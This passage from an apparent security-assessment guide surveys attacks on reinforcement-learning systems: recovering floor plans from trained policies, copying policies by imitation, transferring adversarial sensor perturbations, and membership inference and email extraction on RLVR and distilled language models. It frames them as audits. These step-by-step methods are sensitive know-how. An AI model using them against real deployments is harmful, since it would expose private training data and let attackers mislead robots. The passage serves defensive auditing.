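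### Running the tests on a simulated system

There seems to be no published test of secure aggregation against gradient inversion in federated reinforcement learning. The arithmetic of masks, subtraction and repeated sums is the same for any kind of training, but recovery rates measured on image classifiers may not apply to reinforcement learning. Neighbouring steps of a trajectory resemble each other, which could help an attacker or make the records harder to separate. Bhujel and colleagues tested TRACE on averages of consecutive steps, but only for one robot at a time. The effect of this similarity is unknown for sums over several sites and for large batches.

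The assessor can run three simulated sites with the real network, optimiser and batch size, and save every broadcast. The assessor first subtracts consecutive broadcasts, divides each first-layer unit's weight changes by its bias change, and checks whether any of the results match the true states. The assessor then runs the inversion attacks on the sum of all three gradients, once with consecutive transitions and once with shuffled ones.

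To test for disaggregation, the assessor runs one round with every site and another with one site left out, then compares the difference between the two sums with that site's true gradient. The test should include the case where the coordinator sends the same weights in both rounds. Finally, the assessor sends one site different weights from the others. If the round still produces a readable sum, nothing in the system would stop a malicious coordinator from isolating a site.

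## Testing what a trained policy reveals about its environment

The warehouses' finished policy may reveal the buildings' layout to a customer who buys it, even though the customer never sees a gradient or a broadcast. A robot trained on a single floor plan can earn as much reward by memorising the best move at each spot as by learning to steer around whatever its sensors detect. Someone who reads off the memorised moves can then try to work out the floor plan.

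In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) used deep Q-learning to train an agent to reach a goal without hitting obstacles in a grid world, a simulated room divided into squares. The agent saw the room from above. When the team removed all the obstacles, the agent still took its old route around them.

Pan and colleagues then tried to recover an environment's *dynamics*, the rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. For a robot in a building, the dynamics include the walls, because a wall stops it from moving forward. The attack targets the whole environment, whereas other attacks try to recognise individual training records.

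The attacker can submit states to the policy and see its output, but not its weights. The study assumes the worst case, in which the attacker also knows the possible states and actions, the distribution of starting states, and the reward function. A competitor who owns the same model of robot might know most of this about the warehouses.

### Searching for a floor plan

The task in the first attack was to recover 20 random floor plans of 7 × 7 squares. The robot's state was eight distances measured by a laser scanner, and it could move in four directions or stay put. The attacker knew that all the free squares were connected, that there was one goal, and that the walls were one square thick. Even if the goal's position is known, each of the other 48 squares could be wall or free space, which gives about 281 trillion combinations before these constraints exclude any.

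Pan and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best guesses and recombines them:

1. Generate a set of random floor plans that obey the rules.
2. Train a policy for each plan, and count the states in which it agrees with the target policy.
3. Keep the plans with the highest counts.
4. Fill the remaining places with new plans. To make one, choose two good plans, replace a stretch of squares in the first with the same stretch from the second, and flip each square with a probability of 5%. Discard any plan that breaks the rules.
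5. Go back to step 2, and after a set number of rounds return the plan with the highest count.

They ran the search from eight random starts and kept the best-scoring plan. For a Q-learning policy, "agreement" meant choosing the same action. A policy trained by policy gradient gives a probability for each action, so they compared the probabilities instead. The table shows the share of squares that each search correctly identified as wall or free space:

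| Target policy | Random search | Search by reinforcement learning | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 61.31% | 81.63% | 89.55% |
| Policy gradient | 68.55% | 71.42% | 95.83% |

On a map of this size, 95.83% means about two wrong squares and 89.55% about five. The genetic search took between 68 and 75 minutes. Pan and colleagues call 95.83% an average in their abstract, but in the results they describe the table's figures as the best recovery rates. They don't report how well an attacker could do without the policy. If 70% of the squares in a typical plan are free, guessing that every square is free would score 70%.

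They attribute the better result for policy gradient to the action probabilities, which contain more information than a single action. The two kinds of policy were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. Returning only an action may not hide the probabilities, because an attacker can submit the same state many times and count how often each action is returned. Estimating a probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 queries.

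The set-up made memorisation especially likely. The network's only inputs were the eight distances, which did not directly show where the goal was, so it had to learn the goal's location from the map. The warehouse robots also receive the distance and direction to their destination, which changes from trip to trip. Their policy has less need to memorise one route, so the recovery rates may not apply to them.

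### Choosing from a list of candidates

In the second attack, the attacker has a list of candidate environments and must decide which one the policy was trained in. The attacker trains several policies in each candidate, then runs every policy in all the candidates and records the mean and variance of its total reward in each one. With six candidates, that gives 12 numbers per policy. The attacker trains a classifier to predict a policy's training environment from these numbers, then runs the target policy in the same candidates and gives its 12 numbers to the classifier.

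Pan and colleagues trained 32 policies per candidate, used eight to train the classifier and tested it on the rest:

| Simulation | What differed between candidates | Candidates | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 81.3% | 17% |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot | The same three properties | 6 | 82.3% | 17% |
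| Bipedal Walker | Speed setting of the robot's body | 9 | 88.9% | 11% |
| TORCS, a racing game | Friction of the road and its surroundings | 5 | 94.3% | 20% |

Such properties could reveal which version of a robot a company uses, or what its floors are made of. A policy doesn't always perform best in the environment it was trained in. For example, a driving policy trained on a normal road did equally well on rough and very rough roads. The classifier could still often identify the training road because it used the rewards from all five roads.

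These accuracies apply only when the real environment is among the candidates. If it isn't, the classifier still outputs one of them. The attacker also has to run the policy for whole episodes in every candidate, which is easy with a copy of the weights but takes many queries through an online service.

### Why several environments fit one policy

An attacker generally can't determine an environment's dynamics from a policy alone, because different dynamics can lead to the same policy. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that a move to the right succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in place. Going right is the best move in cells 1 to 3 whether p is 0.5 or 1. An attacker who sees a policy that always goes right can't tell which value is correct, however many queries they make. Pan and colleagues needed the building rules or the list of candidates to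 exclude most of the alternatives. Inferring the reward function from a policy is difficult for the same reason.

A policy that can pursue many different goals gives the attacker more to work with. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an attacker can estimate the dynamics by giving such a policy a series of either-or goals. Suppose p is 0.7 in cell 2. The attacker asks the robot to attempt the move from that cell ten times and achieve one of two results:

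- start with a left move, then succeed at most k times
- start with a right move, then succeed more than k times

A capable robot chooses the more likely result, so its first move reveals which result that is. With k = 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so the robot starts right. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 62%, so it starts left. If the robot always chooses correctly, an observer can infer from this switch that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range.

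The theorem limits the error of the estimate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the policy can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall below the best possible. For p = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell as the agent became able to handle longer goals, even though it failed completely at some of them.

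Their theorem assumes that the policy is deterministic and observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Randomising the actions makes the estimate less accurate but doesn't prevent it, provided δ is below one half.

These results don't cover the warehouse policy, because it accepts one destination at a time and a customer can't ask it to choose between two sequences of outcomes. Richens and colleagues also prove that a policy that optimizes only for the next step need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Neither result shows how much an ordinary navigation policy leaks.

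### Whether training in many environments helps

Pan and colleagues suggest that policies trained to work in many environments would leak less. If a robot learns to plan a route through any building, its policy doesn't depend on one floor plan, so their search would recover little. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it. Every policy they attacked was trained on one map or one configuration.

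Their driving results suggest that a policy can generalise somewhat and still leak a lot about its training environment. The policy trained on a normal road also worked on two rougher ones, yet the classifier identified the five training roads with 94.3% accuracy overall. But each policy had trained on only one road, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if they had trained on all five.

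The suggestion by Pan and colleagues is compatible with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which links more general policies to more accurate recovery, because the theorem covers many goals in one environment rather than many environments. Training a policy in more buildings could make it harder to connect to one building, but could also make it easier to recover physical facts that all the buildings share. For example, if every warehouse uses the same robot, adding a fourth warehouse does not hide the robot's motor power.

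For now, an assessor shouldn't count varied training as a protection without measuring its effect. Three warehouses are also few enough that a network with 69,635 weights might memorise parts of all of them.

### Three ways to copy a policy

Some attackers want the policy itself, either to use it without paying or to study its weaknesses. A stolen checkpoint gives them an exact copy, but they also need to know the network's structure and input format. The sizes of the weight arrays reveal much of the structure, and the software on a stolen robot would normally reveal the rest.

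A broadcast of the weights is as useful to an attacker as a saved checkpoint, so an intruder in IMPALA or Ape-X needs to compromise only one actor. In federated training, a warehouse that leaves the project after the last round keeps the finished policy, and only a contract can stop the warehouse from using it.

An attacker without access to a policy's weights can train a new network to imitate its actions. Chen, Guo and colleagues did this in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) without knowing the policy's structure or training method. The attacker runs the policy in its normal environment, observes the states and actions, and proceeds in two stages.

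The first stage identifies the training algorithm. For each of two games, Chen and colleagues trained 50 policies with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 sequences of actions from each policy. They trained a classifier to predict the algorithm from a sequence of up to 200 actions. In Cart-Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 99% depending on the algorithm.

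These figures may be somewhat high. The team split the recorded sequences at random into training and test sets, so sequences from the same policy could appear in both, and the classifier might have learned to recognise individual policies. Their test on policies with different training settings is a better guide. Average accuracy in that test was 78% to 80%. It was 71.6% for policies with an extra layer.

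In the second stage, the attacker trains a copy of the target policy using *generative adversarial imitation learning*. The copy acts in the environment while another network learns to distinguish its behaviour from the target's. Training adjusts the copy until that network can no longer distinguish the two. The attacker repeats the process until the copy earns as much reward as the target.

In Cart-Pole, copies trained with the same algorithm as the target often matched its reward, while those trained with a different one rarely did. For one target trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, Chen and colleagues compared the copy's action probabilities with the target's using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states. A policy trained independently with PPO behaved quite differently, so learning the same task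 with the same algorithm does not by itself explain the match.

*Watermarks* are secret responses to unusual states that let an owner prove where a policy came from. The copies did as well as the watermarked originals at the normal task, but only the originals responded correctly in the owner's test. This is unsurprising, because the attacker watches the policy only in ordinary states.

Chen and colleagues tested the imitation stage only in Cart-Pole, which has two actions, and copying a policy took about as much effort as training a new one. An attacker who has the environment and the reward could therefore train one instead. Imitation makes more sense for someone who wants the target's exact behaviour, including its mistakes.

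Later attacks needed less access, and by 2024 researchers had copied control policies without access to the environment or the states the policies normally receive. They found that a policy is harder to imitate on its usual states than on others, which gives an attacker a clue to what those states look like. *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) describes an attack that infers a policy's training settings from its responses to specially chosen states, and reports more than 90% accuracy in some cases, including PPO on Cart-Pole.

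One possible defence is to make a policy less predictable. In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) train a group of policies that all perform well but whose combined behaviour is a bad example to learn from. For example, one policy might go clockwise around a pillar and another anticlockwise, so a copy that mixed their moves would keep turning back. This defence can't protect weights the attacker already has.

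### How a copy helps an attacker fool the original

An *evasion attack* changes a policy's input slightly so that the policy chooses the wrong action. Someone who knows the weights can calculate which changes will work. The small Q-function used earlier to demonstrate gradient inversion has weights (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) and bias 0.1. Suppose it gives the value of the action "right", and the function for "left" has weights (0.3, −0.1, 0.1) and bias 0.05. In the state (2, −1, 0.5), right is worth 0.9 and left 0.8, so the robot goes right.

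Right's weights exceed left's by (0.1, 0.2, 0.1), so lowering any of the three inputs reduces right's lead. If the attacker lowers each input by 0.26, right is worth 0.718 and left 0.722, so the robot goes left. In a deep network, the attacker learns which way to change each input from the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and needs the weights to calculate it.

An imitation can stand in for them. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, had already copied policies this way a year before Chen and colleagues called their own attack the first. They recorded a Cart-Pole policy, trained an imitation on the recordings, calculated small input changes that fooled the imitation, and applied them to the original. For a target trained by deep Q-learning, the number of changes that also fooled the original, per 500-step episode, depended strongly on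 how much they had recorded:

| Recorded steps | Successful changes per episode |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 2,500 | 78.2 |
| 5,000 | 175.1 |

Five thousand steps is only ten full episodes, and the imitations hadn't yet learned to play well. An attacker with the exact weights doesn't have to rely on attacks transferring from an imitation, because any change that fools the copy also fools the original when it receives the same input. The attacker still needs a way to alter the robot's sensor readings.

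Hiding the weights and limiting queries won't necessarily prevent these attacks. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) found that input changes calculated on one robot policy could reduce another's success by up to 88%, 99% and 100% on three tasks. Their policies had learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that builds a substitute policy entirely from recordings of safe behaviour and sends no queries to the target.

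### Testing the warehouse policy

The assessor can begin by simulating each warehouse without its shelves. If the robot still detours around where the shelves stood, the policy has probably memorised part of the layout. The assessor should also run a policy trained in other buildings for comparison, because an empty warehouse may produce scanner readings unlike any in either policy's training.

To find out whether a policy reveals that warehouse C was used in training, the assessor trains one set of policies on warehouses A, B and C, and another on A, B and a different building, using several random seeds for each set. The assessor then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart by their rewards in all four buildings, and tests it on policies it hasn't seen. An accuracy near 50% means this attack does no better than guessing. Repeating the test with ten and then 30 training buildings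 would show whether more varied training reduces the leak.

If an attacker could plausibly simulate the building, the assessor also runs the floor-plan search. The assessor should compare the result with a baseline, such as the best guess from plans of similar warehouses without the policy. The search should use the output customers receive, whether a single action or all three action values.

To test how well a customer could copy the policy, the assessor records as many steps as a customer could in, say, a week, trains an imitation on them, and measures how often it agrees with the original in new states. The assessor also measures this for an independently trained policy. If that policy agrees with the original almost as often as the imitation does, the recordings have added little. The assessor then uses both the imitation and the independent policy to calculate altered scanner readings,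 and counts how many change the original's action. Customers whose robots store the weights don't need an imitation, so to test what they could do, the assessor should calculate the altered readings on the original policy.

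## Testing whether training data can be recognised in a trained policy

The tests in the last section are attempts to recover something about a whole building or robot. *Membership inference* is narrower. The attacker already has a particular record, such as a trajectory or a prompt, and tries to find out whether the developer trained a policy on it.

Knowing that a record was in the training data can itself be sensitive. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used hospital discharge records as one of their test cases because being in such a dataset shows that someone was a patient. In the warehouse example, a competitor who had a recording of one robot's route could confirm that the building's owner took part in the project. A fourth warehouse that withdrew before training began could run the same test on its own recordings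 to check whether the others had used its data anyway.

### Why accuracy can mislead

An attack gives each record a score and calls the record a *member* of the training data if the score is above a chosen threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of real members that the attack identifies. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Researchers report the results in several ways:

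- Accuracy is the share of correct answers, usually on equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing scores 50%.
- AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.
- The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is the share of members identified when the threshold is so strict that only, say, 0.1% of non-members pass it.

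Suppose an auditor has 10,000 prompts, and a developer trained on 100 of them. The auditor can choose between two attacks:

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy on equal numbers | Members found | Non-members accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80 | 1,980 |
| Attack B | 10% | 0.1% | 55% | 10 | about 10 |

Attack A has much higher accuracy than Attack B, but 96% of the examples it flags as members are not members. Although Attack B misses most members, about half of the examples it flags are members.

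Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. They illustrate why with a simple attack that treats a low loss as a sign that an example was in the training data. On an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no training images.

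### Recognising a robot's trajectories

Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early test on control policies. They studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only from data collected beforehand. One program collected trajectories from simulated robots, and BCQ then trained a policy on them. The attacker can run the finished policy and watch its actions, but can't see its weights. The attack works as follows:

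1. Collect other trajectories and train substitute policies on them with the same algorithm. Researchers call these *shadow models*.
2. Run the substitutes and record their actions.
3. Pair each recording with a stored trajectory that begins in the same state, keeping only the actions. Some of the stored trajectories come from that substitute's training data and others don't.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart.
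5. Run the target policy from the starting state of the suspect trajectory, and give the classifier the resulting pair.

The attacker can also test a group of trajectories at once, which suits a case where all of them come from one person or site. The table shows accuracy for the shortest and longest episodes that the team tried, with 50 pairs in each group:

| Robot | Steps per episode | Single trajectory | Group |
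|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 → 500 | 67% → 84% | 72% → 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 10 → 200 | 55% → 81% | 65% → 96% |
| Ant | 10 → 200 | 62% → 79% | 88% → 98% |

In their abstract, Gomrokchi and colleagues report accuracies above 84% for single trajectories and above 97% for groups in all three tasks. But in their detailed results, accuracy for single trajectories reaches 84% only in Hopper, and accuracy for HalfCheetah groups is 96%.

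They attribute the rise with episode length to training progress. Longer episodes produced better policies, whose actions had a more predictable relationship to the training data. But a longer episode also gives the classifier more actions to compare, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise comes from training progress.

The attack also relies on the order of the actions. Its accuracy fell sharply when the team trained the classifier on actions drawn at random instead of on real sequences. BCQ's replay buffer shuffles the transitions before training, but the attack still worked, so shuffling didn't remove the time pattern it relies on.

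These accuracies are too low to support a claim that a particular trajectory was used in training. For the longest Hopper episodes, the attack found 75% of all members, and 92% of the trajectories it labelled as members were members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that implies a false-positive rate of about 6.5%. At that rate, the attack would wrongly label about 640 of the 9,900 non-members in the earlier example as members.

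The results may also depend on the set-up. BCQ is designed to choose actions similar to those in its data, which probably makes that data easier to recognise than with other algorithms. If the non-member trajectories came from a separately trained collecting program, the classifier could have learned to recognise that program's style of movement instead of individual trajectories. A warehouse robot chooses among only three actions, while these robots set between three and eight continuous motor values at every step, so the classifier would have less to compare in a warehouse route.

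An auditor may not be able to run the policy in its environment. For policies trained offline, *TrajDeleter* (2024) describes an alternative that feeds a trajectory's recorded states to the policy, scores the policy's chosen actions with a value function, and uses the resulting sequence of values as evidence. The more obvious test of comparing the loss on the suspect trajectory with the loss on others barely separated trajectories used in training from those that were not.

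### Prompts without a fixed answer

Most membership tests for language models also look for a low loss. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given answer to each prompt, so the model usually assigns that answer a higher probability afterwards. In RLVR, the model has no given answer to reproduce because it learns from its own responses, which differ each time the prompt comes up.

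In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 13 variants of existing tests on RLVR models. Some scored the reference answer and others the model's own responses. The best AUC was 0.645, and no variant identified more than 1.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Their own method, Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA), compares the model with its earlier version from before RLVR. The auditor needs both sets of weights, a program that checks answers, and some prompts whose membership is already known. For each prompt, the auditor does the following:

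1. Sample eight responses from each model.
2. Check the answers and calculate each model's success rate. For example, the old model might solve the problem twice in eight attempts and the new one seven times.
3. For every token in the new model's responses, find the probability that each model gives it. If u is the old probability divided by the new one, the drift for that token is u − log u − 1. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.8 has u = 0.25 and a drift of 0.64, while an unchanged token has a drift of 0. Average the drift over the tokens and responses.
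4. Calculate how much more probable the new model finds its responses than the old model does. Also divide this figure by the response's length after compression, so that repetitive text doesn't dominate.
5. Give all these numbers to a classifier trained on the prompts with known membership.

Liu and colleagues tested DIBA on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips prompts when the sampled responses are all correct or all incorrect.

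| Model | AUC | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | AUC, already solved | AUC, never solved | AUC, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 0.713 | 7.3% | 0.551 | 0.687 | 0.765 |
| DAPO, 3B | 0.835 | 15.4% | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.912 |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.749 | 8.4% | 0.525 | 0.661 | 0.877 |
| DAPO, 7B | 0.819 | 10.7% | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.937 |

The overall AUC averaged about 0.8, and the new model's success rate contributed most to it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the success rate alone identified almost nobody, and drift was the most useful single measure.

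The figures at 0.1% are less precise than they look. They come from 508 prompts, and even if all were non-members, 0.1% would be half a prompt. The column therefore shows roughly the share of members that scored higher than every non-member in a small test. It doesn't establish that DIBA would wrongly flag only one prompt in a thousand as a member.

DIBA does little better than guessing on prompts that both versions of the model always solve. Such prompts barely change the model, because GRPO's advantages are zero when a whole group of responses is correct. An owner whose problems are easy for the base model therefore can't use DIBA to tell whether a developer trained on them. Easy prompts also cause most of the false positives, because a model that gets better at mathematics improves on similar problems it wasn't trained on.

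Early in training, DIBA did no better than chance. Its AUC rose as the model's success on training prompts increasingly exceeded its success on new ones. A full run lasted 60 passes through the data, so the signal may be much weaker in a model trained for only a few passes.

### Auditing with less access

An outside auditor usually doesn't know whether any given prompt was used in the developer's training. In the *grey-box* version of DIBA, the auditor trains a substitute model on public problems, so membership is known, then uses that model to train a classifier and applies the classifier to the suspect model. With carefully chosen public data, the AUC stayed above 0.7. The classifier worked better when trained on data where members were hard to distinguish from non-members than on data where they stood out.

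A classifier trained on either the 3-billion-parameter model or the larger one transferred fairly well to the other. Transfer between GRPO and DAPO was much worse, especially at low false-positive rates, so the auditor needs to know or guess the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues trained only one substitute model for their test of public data, and they call the test exploratory. When the auditor could see only the text of the responses and used GRPO-trained substitutes, it identified less than 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

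*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text responses. The auditor samples several responses to a prompt and measures how much they differ, because RLVR makes responses to training prompts more alike than responses to new ones. *LaRA* (2026) describes a test that needs access to the network's internal activity, where it looks for traces of training, and applies it to released models whose training data is public.

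### Learning from a teacher that has the answers

*On-policy distillation* is a related training method that replaces the reward with a second model. A student model writes a response, a teacher model gives its probabilities for each possible next token, and the student learns to match them. The teacher may also see a reference answer that the student doesn't, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case. Keeping the notes out of the student's input might seem to protect them.

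Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested whether the student still reveals which records the teacher used. Their attacker has the prompt and reference answer of a suspect record, and can ask the student for the probability of any token. The attacker also knows the base model, the teacher and the training settings, and has similar data for training substitutes. The attack has three steps:

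1. Train eight reference models in the same way, without the suspect record.
2. Sample eight responses from the student, showing it both the prompt and the reference answer.
3. For each token, subtract the highest log-probability that any reference model gives it from the student's log-probability. Count positive gaps in full and negative gaps at a small weight, then average.

The gap is positive when the student gives a token a higher probability than all eight reference models, which learned from similar problems. If the student's probability is 0.6 and the highest reference probability is 0.3, the gap is log 2, or about 0.69. The reference models matter because training on any mathematics problem makes the words of mathematical solutions more likely. In one mathematics test, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap, so averaging the ordinary loss hid them.

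Lu and colleagues attacked 15 students, covering five base models and three subjects (mathematics, medical questions and programming). Each test had 512 members and 512 non-members. The attack's AUC averaged 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing method on each student. At a false-positive rate of 1%, or about five non-members, the attack identified 21% to 74% of members.

Most of the improvement came from looking at newly sampled responses. The best of the existing methods tested on the same responses reached an average AUC of 0.826. DIBA's AUC on these students ranged from 0.472 to 0.623. *Policy Alignment* (2026), which also studies distillation, notes that DIBA's drift measures still apply to distillation but that an outside auditor lacks the information needed for its reward measures.

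Hiding the probabilities weakened the attack but did not stop it, because the attacker can still submit the beginning of a response and check whether the student's most likely next token matches the one in the sample. This text-only version had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85. The original attack still reached an AUC between 0.72 and 0.88 when the reference models were trained on a different mathematics dataset.

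Lu and colleagues also tried two defences on one of the students. Training only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, reduced the AUC to between 0.65 and 0.79. Adding differential privacy to LoRA brought the AUC close to 0.5, but the student gained less than 0.1 percentage points over its base model on medical questions and programming.

### Extracting data that training never touched

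Reinforcement learning can also expose records from an earlier stage of training. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three language models with GRPO on 1,052 factual questions, such as a public figure's date of birth. None of the questions contained an email address. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, a public collection that is common in language-model training data. They excluded addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name.

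| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 200 | 27 of 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 of 200 | 74 of 200 |

The models never produced any of the 100 invented addresses the team used as a control, so the increase wasn't just a greater willingness to guess. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of the requests both before and after. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only refusals and ability before a release would have missed the increase.

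A likely explanation is that the training rewarded models for retrieving rare facts, and an email address is another rare fact. The comparison doesn't show whether supervised training on the same questions would have had the same effect. Zhang and Mireshghallah report the checkpoint with the highest recall for each model, so the "after" figures come from the worst point of each run, which may not be its end. They tested only one collection and one kind of personal data.

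Membership inference on the GRPO data can't detect this leak, because the addresses weren't in that data. An assessor has to test separately for memorised personal data, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Models can reproduce their reinforcement learning prompts too. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, gave Open-Reasoner-Zero only the opening of its usual conversation format and let it continue. It consistently wrote a question, a line of reasoning and an answer, and among 100,000 outputs some questions matched training prompts word for word. Many training prompts were also more likely under the trained model than under the base model, with the probability of some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

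In a further experiment, Barbero and colleagues extracted a set of problems from a model trained by reinforcement learning and used them to train a new model. The new model performed about as well as the original on mathematics tests. A company's private prompt collection may therefore leak through a model it releases. The attacker must be able to control the conversation format, which is possible with open models but not with most online services.

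### Using a membership test as evidence

The same attacks can help people whose data a developer took without permission. The owner of a private set of programming problems can use DIBA to look for signs that a released model was trained on them. Benchmark makers also want to know whether a model was trained on their test questions, because that makes its score misleading. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing methods that detect such contamination.

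But a high score from a membership test doesn't prove that a model was trained on the data. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that the accuser would have to show how often the test gives the same result for a model that never saw the data. An outsider can't find this out by retraining a large model without the disputed records, and doesn't know exactly what else was in its training set.

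Similar records make this harder. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often misclassify non-members that closely resemble a member. A developer could use such errors to discredit the auditor in court. Robots produce many near-duplicate records because two trips down the same corridor may differ by only a few centimetres. A test might correctly show that the developer trained on trips down that corridor without showing whose recordings they were.

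An owner can prepare better evidence before sharing any data by adding *canaries*, which are records created for a later test. For example, the owner writes 1,000 problems of the same kind, puts one chosen at random into the dataset and keeps the other 999 secret. If the model never trained on the dataset, the included problem has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest score, so the owner knows the false-positive rate without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues consider canary tests sound, along with tests that use watermarked data or extract the data itself.

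For RLVR, the canaries should be problems that the base model solves some of the time, because DIBA performs poorly on the others. They must also appear in training often enough to leave a trace. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, put 532 canaries into a training run and detected no leak, but the run used each canary less than twice on average. They draw no conclusion from this about how well their protection works.

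### Running and reading an audit

The developer of a policy can run a stronger audit than an outsider because the developer controls what goes into training. For the warehouses, the assessor first decides what counts as one record. A single transition reveals little, but a week of one robot's data could identify a site. The assessor then sets aside a random half of these records before training. If the training data came from March and the held-out data from April instead, a classifier could tell them apart just by detecting a change in the shelves.

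The assessor trains several substitute policies on other random halves of similar data, using the real algorithm and the same number of passes, to provide examples for the attack classifier. As a control, the assessor also trains a second classifier on the records alone, without the policy's behaviour. If this second classifier does better than chance, members and non-members differ in some way unrelated to the policy, and the assessor has to fix the split before going on.

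Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes thousands of non-members. If none of 3,000 non-members passes a threshold fixed beforehand, the assessor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. This assumes that the records are independent, so it doesn't hold for trips by the same robot on the same day. With only a few hundred non-members, it is better to report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate and give the counts. The held-out set should include near-duplicates of training records, and the assessor should report their results separately.

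The developer of a language model has the checkpoint from before RLVR and knows which prompts went into training, so it can run the strongest version of DIBA. The assessor groups the results by how often the base model solved each prompt, because a low overall score may only mean that most prompts were easy. The assessor should repeat the test with text-only access if that is all customers will have, and run the email-address test on both checkpoints with personal data that the base model is likely to have memorised.

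The inventory entry might read "Using 3,000 held-out prompts, DIBA identified 9% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. It identified 16% among prompts the base model sometimes solved, and did no better than chance among prompts the base model always solved." The entry should name the attack even if it finds nothing, because Lu and colleagues identified many members in models where older tests had found almost none.

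## Checking the reward signal for leaks and manipulation

DIBA, the membership test for RLVR models, relies heavily on a model's success rate, which is an average of its rewards. Individual rewards can disclose more than this average. If a hospital trains a treatment policy with a reward of 1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, anyone who reads the rewards learns whether each patient recovered. A delivery company might subtract 1 point for every minute of delay and 30 for a damaged parcel, and a competitor who saw these penalties would learn how the company weighs speed against care.

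A language model's rewards can reveal the answers to a test. Suppose a verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who can submit answers to a four-option multiple-choice question and see the rewards needs at most three tries to identify the correct option. Anyone who intercepts a response along with its reward of 1 learns the answer without submitting anything.

In IMPALA, Ape-X and SEED RL, the actors send rewards as part of their experience, so anyone who can read those messages can see the rewards. An attacker who can't read the messages may still be able to calculate the rewards from other numbers or infer them from the policy's behaviour.

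### Calculating rewards from advantages

An operator who removes the rewards from a log may leave the advantages in. With GRPO and rewards of 0 or 1, the advantages contain almost the same information. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct response gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of eight:

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
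|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 |
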